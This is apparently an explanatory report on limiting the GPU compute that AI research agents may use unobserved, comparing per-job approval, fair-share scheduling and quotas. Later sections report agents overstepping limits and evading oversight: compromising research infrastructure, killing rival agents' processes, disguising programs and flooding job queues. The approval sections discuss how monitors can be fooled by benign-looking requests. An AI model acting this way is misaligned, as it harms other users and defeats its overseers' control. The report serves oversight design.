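# Compute Budgets, Standing Quotas and Spending Limits for AI Research Agents

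## AI research agents, compute jobs and what counts as unobserved

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, launches and analyses machine-learning experiments with little human direction. Companies that build large AI models now use such agents in their own research, running the experiments on the same expensive hardware that trains their products. Someone therefore has to decide how much of that hardware an agent may use without approval. A person can approve each experiment before it starts, but this gets harder as agents launch more experiments. The alternatives borrow from the ways organisations already share out computers and money among their staff.

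An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, combined with a program that lets it run commands, open files, read the output and choose what to do next. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours, using tools and revising their approach as they go. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of the task. A researcher might type one sentence in the morning and return after lunch to a finished comparison of twelve training methods without having watched any of the runs.

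### Clusters, jobs and GPU-hours

Machine-learning experiments run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A lab keeps large numbers of them in a cluster, a shared set of machines connected by a fast network. To use the cluster, a person or an agent submits a job, which is one program with a stated amount of hardware and time, such as a training script that needs 64 GPUs for at most 20 hours. Software called the scheduler decides which waiting jobs run, when, and on which machines. It queues each job, starts it when enough GPUs are free, and normally stops it when the stated time runs out.

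Compute is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor held for one hour. A job on 64 GPUs for 20 hours comes to 64 × 20 = 1,280 GPU-hours, and so does a job on 1,280 GPUs for one hour. The unit is rough, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one in the same hour. It also counts idle GPUs held by a job, which is reasonable because nobody else can use them. *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, warns users that an idle model server keeps drawing power and keeps other people off its GPUs.

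Agents use compute in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model uses compute to generate plans and code. Labs measure this compute in tokens (fragments of words) and often price it in dollars. The jobs the agent launches also use compute, sometimes far more. An agent can use a few cents' worth of tokens to write a script that occupies 64 GPUs until the next day. A limit on tokens therefore does little to limit jobs. The GPU-hours discussed here are those used by jobs.

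### One experiment from idea to result

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An invented example shows how an agent moves through them.

A researcher decides to test whether a different ordering of the training data makes a small model more accurate, and asks an agent to find out. The agent chooses twelve orderings to compare and a measure of accuracy, then writes the code. It submits a half-hour trial job on one GPU to check that the code works, and fixes a bug. It then submits twelve jobs, one for each ordering, each using 8 GPUs for 5 hours, for a total of 480 GPU-hours. Two of them crash immediately and the agent resubmits them. It compares the results, picks the best ordering and launches a larger run on 64 GPUs for 20 hours to confirm the result. Finally, it writes a one-page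 summary.

The agent has submitted sixteen jobs and used about 1,760 GPU-hours, while the researcher has written one request and read one page. Nearly three quarters of the compute went into the confirmation run, which had not been planned when the researcher made the request. The agent decided on it halfway through, based on its own interpretation of its results.

Researchers can choose how often to check an agent's work along the way. The Kempner Institute advises them to review and steer between stages, and its diagram marks three places to do so: the hypothesis, the coding and execution, and the write-up. An arrow in the diagram runs from analysis back to hypothesis, because results suggest new experiments. This loop can repeat indefinitely without a limit, so the institute tells users in its handbook to give it a stopping criterion and a budget.

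A long loop can also use a lot of compute for little return, even if the agent has no bad intentions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could independently discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, with each thousand dollars buying about 330 GPU-hours at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Their best attempts reached 15% of the improvement that the human-made technique gives.

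### How much research OpenAI delegates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the most detailed public figures on delegation. The company reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been below the total time people worked. The August ratio equals almost 25 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, or roughly one agent running day and night for every person at work. A person who spent the whole workday watching their share of the agents in real time would see less than a third of what the agents did.

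OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents are one likely reason. Another, as OpenAI pointed out, is that the company had much more compute for experiments. The figure does not show how much each contributed.

According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, while code, technical help and the monitoring of runs took up growing amounts. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the agents' work was hardly unobserved. But the decisions OpenAI lists mostly come before or after an experiment, and they do not include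 launching an individual job. Interventions may not make up for this, since a person may well step in where an agent gets stuck rather than where it uses the most compute.

Delegation has grown since. The median researcher's agent use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, was just over $600 a day in mid-August. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's account of a second OpenAI report from November, puts the October figure at $2,400. This fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. On tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, the agents' rate of success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, though, which would raise the rate even if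 the models had not changed.

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These figures describe the agents' activity or the price of their tokens, but none gives the number of GPU-hours that agents committed by launching jobs, which would be the most useful figure.

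### Three things "unobserved" can mean

People who worry that an agent's work goes unobserved may mean any of three things. A job is unapproved if nobody agreed to it before it started, unrecorded if it left no log that a person could consult later, and unexamined if a log exists but nobody has looked at what the job was for.

Suppose the agent submits the 64-GPU confirmation run from the example above at eleven at night without asking anyone. The job is unapproved but recorded, because the scheduler logs the account, the number of GPUs and the starting time, and the cluster keeps a copy of the code. At nine the next morning, the researcher reads that code and sees what the run is for. Someone has now examined the job, but it is still unapproved and has already used 640 GPU-hours.

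Conversely, a job can have an approval and a complete log even though nobody knows what it does. For example, a manager who gets a request labelled "confirmation run, 64 GPUs, 20 hours" may accept it without opening the code, as tired approvers tend to do.

Unrecorded jobs should be rarer, since a scheduler logs whatever passes through it. But an agent that already holds eight GPUs for one job can start a second program on them, and the scheduler's log will still show only one job. An agent might also reach machines that the scheduler does not control. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service on which it ran part of its training.

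Of the three conditions, "recorded but unexamined" is probably the most common, because logging is automatic and takes few resources, while reading logs takes a person's or a monitoring system's time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring, which checks activity after the fact, to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. How much monitoring of this kind counts as examination is a separate question.

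### Unobserved compute

A rule about agents' compute can look strict under one of these meanings and lax under another, so comparing rules requires a common measure. Unobserved compute is the number of GPU-hours an agent can use before a person or an independent check examines what it used them for.

"Can" in that definition refers to the most that the rules permit, though a well-behaved agent may use only a hundredth of it. A lab wants to know this maximum because it cannot know in advance which agent will go wrong. An "independent check" may be software or another AI model, as long as the agent being examined cannot alter it or switch it off. The agent's own summary of its work does not qualify. A log entry or a click is not enough to satisfy "examines". Approval in advance counts if the approver read the code that then ran, but not if they saw only a title and a size.

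For a simple case the measure has a formula. Let G be the largest number of GPUs the agent can hold at once, and T the longest time, in hours, that can pass before someone examines the work. Let C be the hard cap, if there is one, on the GPU-hours the agent may use between examinations; a hard cap is a limit at which the system refuses or stops jobs. Then

unobserved compute = the smaller of G × T and C.

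An agent with up to 64 GPUs and a reviewer who checks once a day can use 64 × 24 = 1,536 GPU-hours unobserved. If the reviewer checks once a week, the figure rises to 64 × 168 = 10,752. A hard cap of 2,000 GPU-hours between reviews would reduce the weekly figure to 2,000 and leave the daily figure unchanged. A lab can reduce unobserved compute by giving agents fewer GPUs, reviewing their work more often, or capping their GPU-hours between reviews. However, fewer GPUs slow down every experiment, more frequent review takes up people's time, and a cap interrupts whatever is running when the agent reaches it.

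### Four designs, and what labs have published

Four designs for governing an agent's jobs can be compared on this measure:

- Under approval of every job, a person looks at each job and agrees to it before the scheduler may start it.
- Under fair-share scheduling, the scheduler lowers the queue priority of users who have recently used more than their assigned portion, without refusing anyone.
- Under a standing quota, the lab grants an agent or a project an amount of compute that renews each period without a new decision.
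- Under spending limits with escalation by size, an agent may launch jobs freely up to a threshold, and anything larger goes to a person, or to a more senior person as the size grows.

As of early December 2026, no AI lab is known to have published a rule on how much compute an agent may commit. OpenAI's September report details how much agents do but gives no such limit. It describes restrictions only on the kind of work and where it runs. In August, for example, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led the company to confine the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, as researchers evidently found other uses for the hardware. Restricting one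 type of job can therefore leave total compute use, which a quota or cap would limit, nearly unchanged.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how well companies oversee the actions of AI agents and how they allocate compute. Such figures would show where a company's compute goes, but not, by themselves, who or what had the authority to send it there.

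The closest thing to a published rule is advice from the Kempner Institute, a university institute, which tells its users to set limits on unattended runs and release allocations they are not using. The advice specifies no number and leaves the budget to the researcher. Labs may well have firmer, unpublished rules. The four designs are options that a lab could adopt, but no public evidence shows which of them, if any, a lab applies to its agents today.

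## Approval of every job

Some universities already require a person's approval before an agent runs any job on their shared clusters. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy forbids agents to create, submit or modify jobs without the user's explicit approval. A longer version, the *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, specifies that an agent may not edit code, run it, evaluate the result and repeat until it reaches a goal, which is how AI research agents normally work. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful does not count as oversight.

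The University of Southern California gives agents more freedom. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, the university's computing centre installed software that shows users each job script before submission, and turned off the bypass mode that lets agents run without asking.

### The case for looking first

The main attraction of approving every job is that a person can reject a bad one before it uses any GPU-hours, whereas someone checking a log finds the problem only after the job has used them. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, advises in its guidelines that AI tools should write workflow scripts but not submit them, so that a person reviews the work before it takes up shared resources.

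A reviewer could have prevented some of the waste in an overnight run by Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on a model-compression contest for 15 hours while the employee in charge slept. The agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours. For five and a half hours it was stuck on a compression step that took too long. It kept raising the time limit, trying 45, 60, 90 and then 120 minutes, but every run timed out. These runs used more than 60 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the total. Then the agent rewrote the step to run on a GPU, and the next experiment finished in 52 minutes. A person who had to approve the third extension might well have asked why the first two had failed. But under per-job approval the whole run would have stopped at the first request, because nobody was awake to answer it.

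If reviewers actually examine each job before it runs, the agent can't use any compute unobserved, no matter how many GPUs it can hold. The other three designs all let the agent use some compute before anyone reviews it.

Approval also makes responsibility somewhat clearer. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users of Purdue University's clusters accountable for whatever an agent does under their account, as though they had typed the commands themselves. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* likewise puts responsibility on the person operating the agent. Both rules apply whether or not that person approved the job. Requiring approval adds a record of who agreed to which job and when, but that person may know nothing about the job if they approved it without reading it.

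### What a 93% approval rate shows

All of this assumes that the approver reads the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, the questions it asks before running a command or changing a file. The company concluded that people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them, which is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share approved at 97%.

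Neither figure alone is good evidence of how carefully people review requests, since most of the requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 95 of every 100 requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer approves 95%, while one who rejects seven good requests and accepts all five bad ones approves 93%. Approval rates also don't show why people approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a string of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust.

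A better test is to plant a bad request and count how many people catch it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated alternative.

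People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required, taking about eight seconds per decision. But they answered only 18 questions, written in plain language, and overreach was common enough to keep them alert.

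Job requests rarely show plainly what the job will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts display a command without its effects, so a person who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. At the University of Southern California, users see the job script so that they can check the account, the part of the cluster and the resources requested. These details show where the job runs and how big it is, but its purpose is usually in the training code that the script calls, so an approver who reads only the script doesn't see what the GPU-hours are for.

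Anthropic responded to the fatigue by having Claude Code ask for permission less often. It first put the agent in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to its project folder but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The company then built an automatic approver, called auto mode, and began making it the default in August 2026. Most of the company's engineering effort has gone into containment, which limits what an agent can reach, rather than into supervising each step. This kind of sandbox protects files and passwords, but once an agent is allowed to submit jobs, it doesn't limit how many the agent submits or how many GPU-hours they use.

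### 910 experiments in eight hours

Fatigue matters more when requests are frequent, and research agents can submit them very often. SkyPilot, whose open-source software launches jobs across clouds, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs and a project called autoresearch. In this project, an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the changes that help. In about 8 hours, or 16 × 8 = 128 GPU-hours, the agent submitted roughly 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. A person approving each experiment would have had to make a decision about every 32 seconds.

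A reviewer could keep up for a while, since many of the experiments changed only a number or two. But the fiftieth request would arrive within half an hour, and well over 90% of the 910 requests would come after it, in the range where Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in twenty. If the reviewer began approving requests without checking them, all 128 GPU-hours would go unobserved even though every job had been approved.

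The reviewing would also cost more than the computing. SkyPilot put the GPU bill at about $260, or 29 cents per experiment, while eight hours of a reviewer's time at an assumed $75 an hour would cost $600. For a big job, reviewing costs much less than computing. The 1,280 GPU-hour confirmation run described earlier would cost about $2,560 at $2 per GPU-hour, and ten minutes of careful reading would add $12.50.

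SkyPilot's experiments were unusually short. Modal's agent submitted an experiment about every eight minutes and used around 2 GPU-hours on each. A person could review jobs properly at that rate, at least during the day.

### The cost of waiting

A request that is quick to read may still wait a long time because the approver is doing something else. Vaughan (2026), in *87% Agent, 13% Human*, summarises a study of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub's Copilot, another coding agent, in which users were idle for a median of 25.2 minutes between turns. This is only a rough guide to how long a job request would wait, since some of those users were presumably reading the agent's work.

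SkyPilot's agent often submitted experiments in waves of 10 to 13, so the whole run comes to about 76 waves of 12. If it had asked for approval once per wave and waited 25.2 minutes each time, it would have waited 32 hours in total. Holding its 16 GPUs during those waits would have left about 510 GPU-hours idle, four times what the experiments used. A single badly timed request can waste just as much. If the 64-GPU confirmation run had to wait overnight for the researcher's approval while the agent kept the GPUs reserved, the wait would waste the 640 GPU-hours that the agent would otherwise have used without review.

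Scheduling can avoid much of this idle time. A job waiting for approval need not hold any GPUs. If the scheduler gives them to other users, the wait delays the agent's own project but doesn't leave hardware idle. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other work took up most of the freed GPUs. Hardware is more likely to sit idle where a team rents GPUs for itself, or at night, when every job in the queue may need an approver who has gone home. Idle time has also become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in rental prices for the H100, the Nvidia chip used for most of SkyPilot's work.

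### Asking less often

An agent can ask for approval of a whole batch. Twelve experiments that differ in one setting take hardly longer to read than one, and in batches of twelve, SkyPilot's 910 decisions would become about 76, or one every six minutes. Alternatively, a person can approve a plan before the work starts, as NERSC, a US national computing centre, recommends for difficult or multi-step tasks. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan only because they want something different, but they would still need to know what it proposed.

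Approving a plan in advance is difficult because experiments depend on earlier results. SkyPilot's agent went through five phases of search that it had not planned in advance. In the second phase, it found that widening the model helped more than any single training setting. A plan specific enough to review might well have left out wider models, and the agent would have had to come back for approval. Approving a plan broad enough to include them, such as "improve the model for eight hours on 16 GPUs", means approving code that does not exist yet and leaving up to 128 GPU-hours unobserved.

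Standing rules have a related weakness. Yan had another 35 participants decide whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They had explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through. Writing the rules may have made people feel safer than they were, but the experiment does not establish the cause, and some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

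A second AI model, used as a classifier, can take over routine approvals by judging each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful commands, and a slower second pass reasons about them. In testing, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, although the second figure comes from only 52 cases. In the later study with planted commands, auto mode caught 89% of them. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

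OpenAI built a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The classifier reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask a person.

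Such a classifier does little to judge a job's purpose. Both companies designed theirs to catch harms such as deleted data, leaked secrets and weakened security, and neither describes a rule about whether an experiment is worth 1,000 GPU-hours. A well-written request for a pointless training run would probably pass. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks benign, or act inside the sandbox, where the classifier does not check actions. A lab could add rules about purpose and compute, and the classifier might then count as an independent check, but neither company has reported testing one this way. Anthropic also cautions against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

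Having people review only unusual jobs would make better use of their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. With three questions per 10,000 actions instead of 720, a reviewer has time to open the code. But this requires a way to tell which jobs are unusual. Size is the easiest criterion, and the one that spending limits use. Novelty and risk are harder to judge, and if the agent writes the description, it can make almost any job sound ordinary. According to the same document, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that show human reviewers benign-looking summaries. Nobody reads the jobs that seem ordinary unless someone samples them afterwards. In a run like SkyPilot's, where hardly any experiment would have stood out, those jobs could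 account for nearly all of the 128 GPU-hours.

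## Fair-share scheduling

Fair-share scheduling removes the need for someone to approve each job. An agent submits as many jobs as it likes, and the scheduler uses each user's recent usage to decide how soon each job runs. It can do this at any hour, for 910 experiments as easily as for ten.

Fair-share scheduling appeals to labs mostly because it keeps expensive hardware busy, since a job starts as soon as enough GPUs are free. When too few are free, users who have had little compute lately go ahead of those who have had a lot. A researcher with one urgent job therefore doesn't have to wait behind an agent that has already run hundreds of jobs.

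### A rule made for students

Fair-share scheduling dates back to the 1980s, when about 1,000 undergraduates and 100 staff shared a computer in a university department. *A Fair Share Scheduler* (Kay and Lauder, 1988) explains that the machine's original scheduler favoured users who ran more programs, so students could increase their share by starting more. When one class had an assignment due, everybody's work slowed down.

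Kay and Lauder's replacement, Share, divided the machine between users instead of programs. It recorded each person's usage, counted older usage less, and gave slower response to anyone above their share. When a class rushed to meet a deadline, it now slowed itself down, and other students often didn't know about the deadline.

They also argued against fixed budgets, under which a user who has spent everything can't use the machine at all. If all users have spent their budgets, the machine sits idle. Their own weekly limits had locked students out just before deadlines even when the machine was lightly loaded. The argument is stronger for a GPU cluster, where an idle hour wastes far more money.

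Kay and Lauder judged Share mainly by how its users reacted, and reported that users found it fair, but it didn't get students to start their assignments earlier. Klamann, in *Opportunity Scheduling*, reported that users of a fair-share system at Los Alamos National Laboratory complained of frustration and unreasonable complexity.

### How Slurm ranks a job

Slurm, a widely used scheduler for computing clusters, applies the same idea to jobs in a queue. Its developer, SchedMD, sets out the calculation in SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*. Leaving out some terms, a job's priority is

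priority = (age weight × age factor) + (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + (size weight × size factor) + …

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the cluster's administrators choose the weights. The age factor rises while a job waits, and the size factor normally favours larger jobs. Other terms can favour certain groups of machines or classes of job.

One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair share a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 1,000, with the age factor reaching 1 after two weeks. Suppose an agent with a fair-share factor of 0.2 has had a job waiting for one week. These two terms give the job 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 points. Another user with a factor of 0.9 who submits a job of the same size gets 9,000 points at once and goes first. Waiting counts for more on the Michigan State University cluster described in MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*, where age and fair share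 can each contribute up to 60,000 points.

To work out the fair-share factor, Slurm measures usage, which by default is the number of ordinary processors (CPUs) a job holds multiplied by the seconds it holds them. A job with 8 CPUs and 8 GPUs therefore counts the same as a job with 8 CPUs and no GPUs, so a lab that kept the default would record little of an agent's use of its most expensive machines. Administrators can correct this by weighting each kind of hardware. Michigan State counts a CPU as 1 and an H200, a recent Nvidia GPU, as 100, so the same job on H200s counts as 808 units an hour instead of 8, before memory is added.

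Slurm then discounts old usage. With a half-life of h days, usage from t days ago counts for 2^(−t/h) of its original amount. The default half-life is seven days, so in an example from Arizona State University's *Slurm Fairshare Score*, 20,000 core-hours used today count as 10,000 a week from now. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), a support engineer calculated that a one-day half-life removes 96.9% of an idle user's recorded usage in five days. The seven-day default removes about 39% in the same time. Administrators have to decide which half-life seems fair. Kay and Lauder used three days for undergraduates, to encourage them to spread their work over the week, and considered 12 hours acceptable on a research machine.

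In the classic version of the algorithm, the last step is

F = 2^(−U/S)

where F is the fair-share factor, S is the portion of the cluster assigned to the user, and U is the user's portion of all recent usage after decay. Someone who has used nothing gets 1, someone exactly at their share gets 0.5, and someone at twice their share gets 0.25. Purdue RCAC's *About Slurm Fairshare on RCAC clusters* lists a real account that owned about 0.77% of a cluster but accounted for 2.18% of recent usage, which gives a factor of about 0.14.

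The penalty can come quickly. In one set of figures from Michigan State, 186 GPU-hours on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, halved a user's fair-share factor. At that rate, Modal's agent, which used 238 GPU-hours overnight, would have finished with a factor of roughly 0.4, though it could still have submitted more jobs.

### Fair Tree

Slurm has used a different algorithm, Fair Tree, by default since version 19.05. It arranges accounts as a tree, with the whole cluster at the top, teams below it and users below the teams. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* defines a score for each account as

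LF = S / U

where S and U now compare the account only with its siblings, meaning the other accounts at the same level under the same parent. A score above 1 means that the account has had less than its share. Slurm sorts the teams by this score, then sorts the users inside each team, and so puts all users in one ranking. A user's final factor depends only on that rank: the first of ten users gets 1.0, the second 0.9 and the last 0.1.

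Suppose two teams of five have equal shares, and a busy agent has pushed team A to 60% of recent usage. Team A scores 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and team B scores 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so all five users on team B rank above everyone on team A. A researcher on team A who hasn't run a job all month gets a fair-share factor of 0.5 at best, behind even the heaviest user on team B. The agent's teammates then have a reason to ask what it has been running, at least when the cluster is busy enough for them to notice the delay.

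The ranking also ignores how far an account is above its share. Team A would be in the same position with 51% of usage as with 90%. Kadlof (2022), in *Understanding fairshare factor*, asked other Slurm users about two groups at the same level that had factors of 0.9 and 0.2, and one user replied that Fair Tree should produce this result. If an agent is already at the bottom of the ranking, using another 1,000 GPU-hours can't lower its factor any further, but it will take longer to recover.

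### 12,000 GPU-hours on a 5% share

Neither algorithm rejects jobs. SchedMD states that users are not cut off when they reach their fair share, and that jobs from over-served accounts still run when the machine would otherwise go idle. A share affects who goes first only when several users want the same GPUs.

Suppose researchers submit nothing to a 1,000-GPU cluster for 12 hours on a holiday. An agent with a 5% share would nominally get 50 GPUs, or 50 × 12 = 600 GPU-hours. But with no other jobs waiting, the scheduler will start the agent's jobs on every GPU, so the agent can use 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 GPU-hours before anyone returns to examine the work. That is twenty times its nominal share and, at $2 per GPU-hour, costs $24,000. In the formula for unobserved compute, G is the whole cluster, T is however long people stay away, and there is no cap C.

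The agent may not even have exceeded its share in Slurm's accounts. If the cluster had been fully busy for several weeks and the agent had used none of it, the recorded usage of all users with a seven-day half-life would be about 242,000 GPU-hours (1,000 GPUs × 168 hours, divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The agent's 12 hours would account for about 11,700 of these after decay, or 4.8%. That is just under its 5% share, so the classic formula would give it a factor of 0.51. In effect, Slurm averages usage over about ten days, and 5% of ten days on this cluster is 12,000 GPU-hours, which the agent used all at once.

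With a one-day half-life, the same 12 hours would lower the agent's fair-share factor much more, to below 0.02, because the agent would account for 29% of recorded usage. After five idle days, however, nearly all of that usage would have decayed.

On a busy cluster, fair share does restrain the agent. If other users always have jobs waiting, an agent with a 5% share gets about 5% of the compute in the long run. Clusters at large AI labs are probably more like this than like the idle holiday cluster, because other work soon took up most of the GPUs that OpenAI withdrew from its Astra models in August.

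Machines can sit idle even when the queue is full, so Slurm also uses backfill, which starts lower-priority jobs if they won't delay a higher-priority one. Purdue RCAC gives the example of a large job that needs eight machines, of which six are idle and two will be busy for another three hours. Slurm can run short jobs on the six until then. If each machine has 8 GPUs, the gap amounts to 6 × 8 × 3 = 144 GPU-hours, more than SkyPilot's agent used for all its 910 experiments. Five-minute training runs fit such gaps well, so an agent with a poor fair-share factor can still get a lot done.

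Heavy users also keep their GPUs until their jobs end, because the fair-share factor orders waiting jobs and normally leaves running ones alone. If an agent starts a 24-hour job on all 1,000 GPUs at midnight, a researcher who arrives at nine with the highest possible factor has to wait until the following midnight. Administrators can prevent this by making the agent's jobs preemptible, so that the scheduler may stop them to make room for others. Purdue has a preemptible class that ranks below its normal jobs. With a similar arrangement, a lab could let the agent use 9,000 GPU-hours overnight and return the machines to its researchers at nine.

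Adding agents would make the division fairer but would not reduce the total. If twenty agents with 5% each all had jobs waiting during the holiday, each would get about 600 GPU-hours, and together they would still use 12,000 GPU-hours that nobody had examined. Limiting the total requires a hard cap. Slurm can also enforce one, but the decay of recorded usage weakens the cap.

### Users who don't wait their turn

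A queue influences its users by making them wait. Kay and Lauder noticed that people gave up when response was poor, particularly if others were getting better service. An agent has less reason to give up. It can leave a hundred jobs in the queue overnight or look for a way around the delay.

On a cluster that ranks jobs mainly by age, users can gain priority by submitting jobs long before they can run. Purdue RCAC explains that a user limited to 24 GPUs could submit 100 one-GPU jobs, and all 100 would start gaining priority immediately, pushing back jobs that other people submitted later. One of Purdue's clusters therefore lets only four of an account's normal jobs gain priority from waiting at any time. People can also submit jobs early, but an agent can submit a hundred with one short script.

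Agents have also overwhelmed a queue. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes agents that were asked to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Fair share offers little protection against this because it measures usage by the compute that jobs consume, and rejected requests consume none.

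The scheduler itself can fail under such a load. Harvard's main research cluster went down after one user's large query for job records exhausted the memory of Slurm's database. According to FAS Research Computing's *Cannon cluster down*, the operators shortened the period a query may cover and asked users to make sure their AI agents also limit queries. They did not say that an agent had caused the crash.

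A more serious problem arises when agents stop each other's work. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others, and they soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. Some disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and some disguised their own programs as harmless system tools.

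The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The setup made conflict almost certain because only one language could win, whereas agents on a cluster can usually all finish if they wait. A truce after a lockout may also come too late for a training run that the lockout interrupted.

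Something similar happened by accident to Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A fault sometimes started them in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests to the model. Many killed the other agents there and used disguised names and decoy programs to try to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping them. Anthropic observed this only once. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, somewhat more often than the earlier Opus 4.8.

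The only account of this kind involving a rival company's agent is a social-media post from June 2026, which described Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cancelling other agents' runs. This is much weaker evidence, because a single post can't establish why the agent did it or how often agents do this.

Fair-share scheduling doesn't correct for one agent cancelling another's job, because it records who used the GPUs but not who benefited. Suppose one agent cancels another's 64-GPU job after 18 of its 20 hours. The 64 × 18 = 1,152 GPU-hours still count as the victim's usage, and the job must restart from the beginning unless it saved its progress. The victim's priority falls while the aggressor's is unchanged, and the aggressor can now compete for the 64 freed GPUs. Repeated cancellations push the victim further down the queue.

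Ordinary permissions prevent much of this. A scheduler normally lets users cancel only their own jobs, but the agents in Anthropic's server test had administrator rights. If several agents run under one researcher's account, however, any of them can cancel the others' jobs or the researcher's. Giving each agent its own account, without administrator rights, would prevent this. It would also let the scheduler count each agent's usage separately.

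## Standing quotas and allocation units

A standing quota limits the total compute an agent can use, which fair share does not. Someone decides once how much compute a project should get each period, and an agent with 10,000 GPU-hours a month can't use 12,000, even if other users leave machines idle over a holiday.

Reviewing a project as a whole instead of job by job saves reviewers a lot of time. SkyPilot's agent ran about 910 experiments on 128 GPU-hours, and at that rate a quota of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 71,000 experiments. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, a four-hour review of the proposal would add $300 to a compute bill of $20,000. The reviewer can also consider whether the research question is worth $20,000, which is hard to judge from one job among thousands.

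The quota is the cap C in the formula for unobserved compute. An agent that can hold 64 GPUs for 30 days could use 64 × 720 = 46,080 GPU-hours, and the quota reduces this to 10,000. Those 10,000 are still unobserved, since the reviewer saw only a plan. If the quota renews every month and nobody checks how the agent used the last one, the unobserved total reaches 120,000 GPU-hours in a year.

### How public supercomputers grant time

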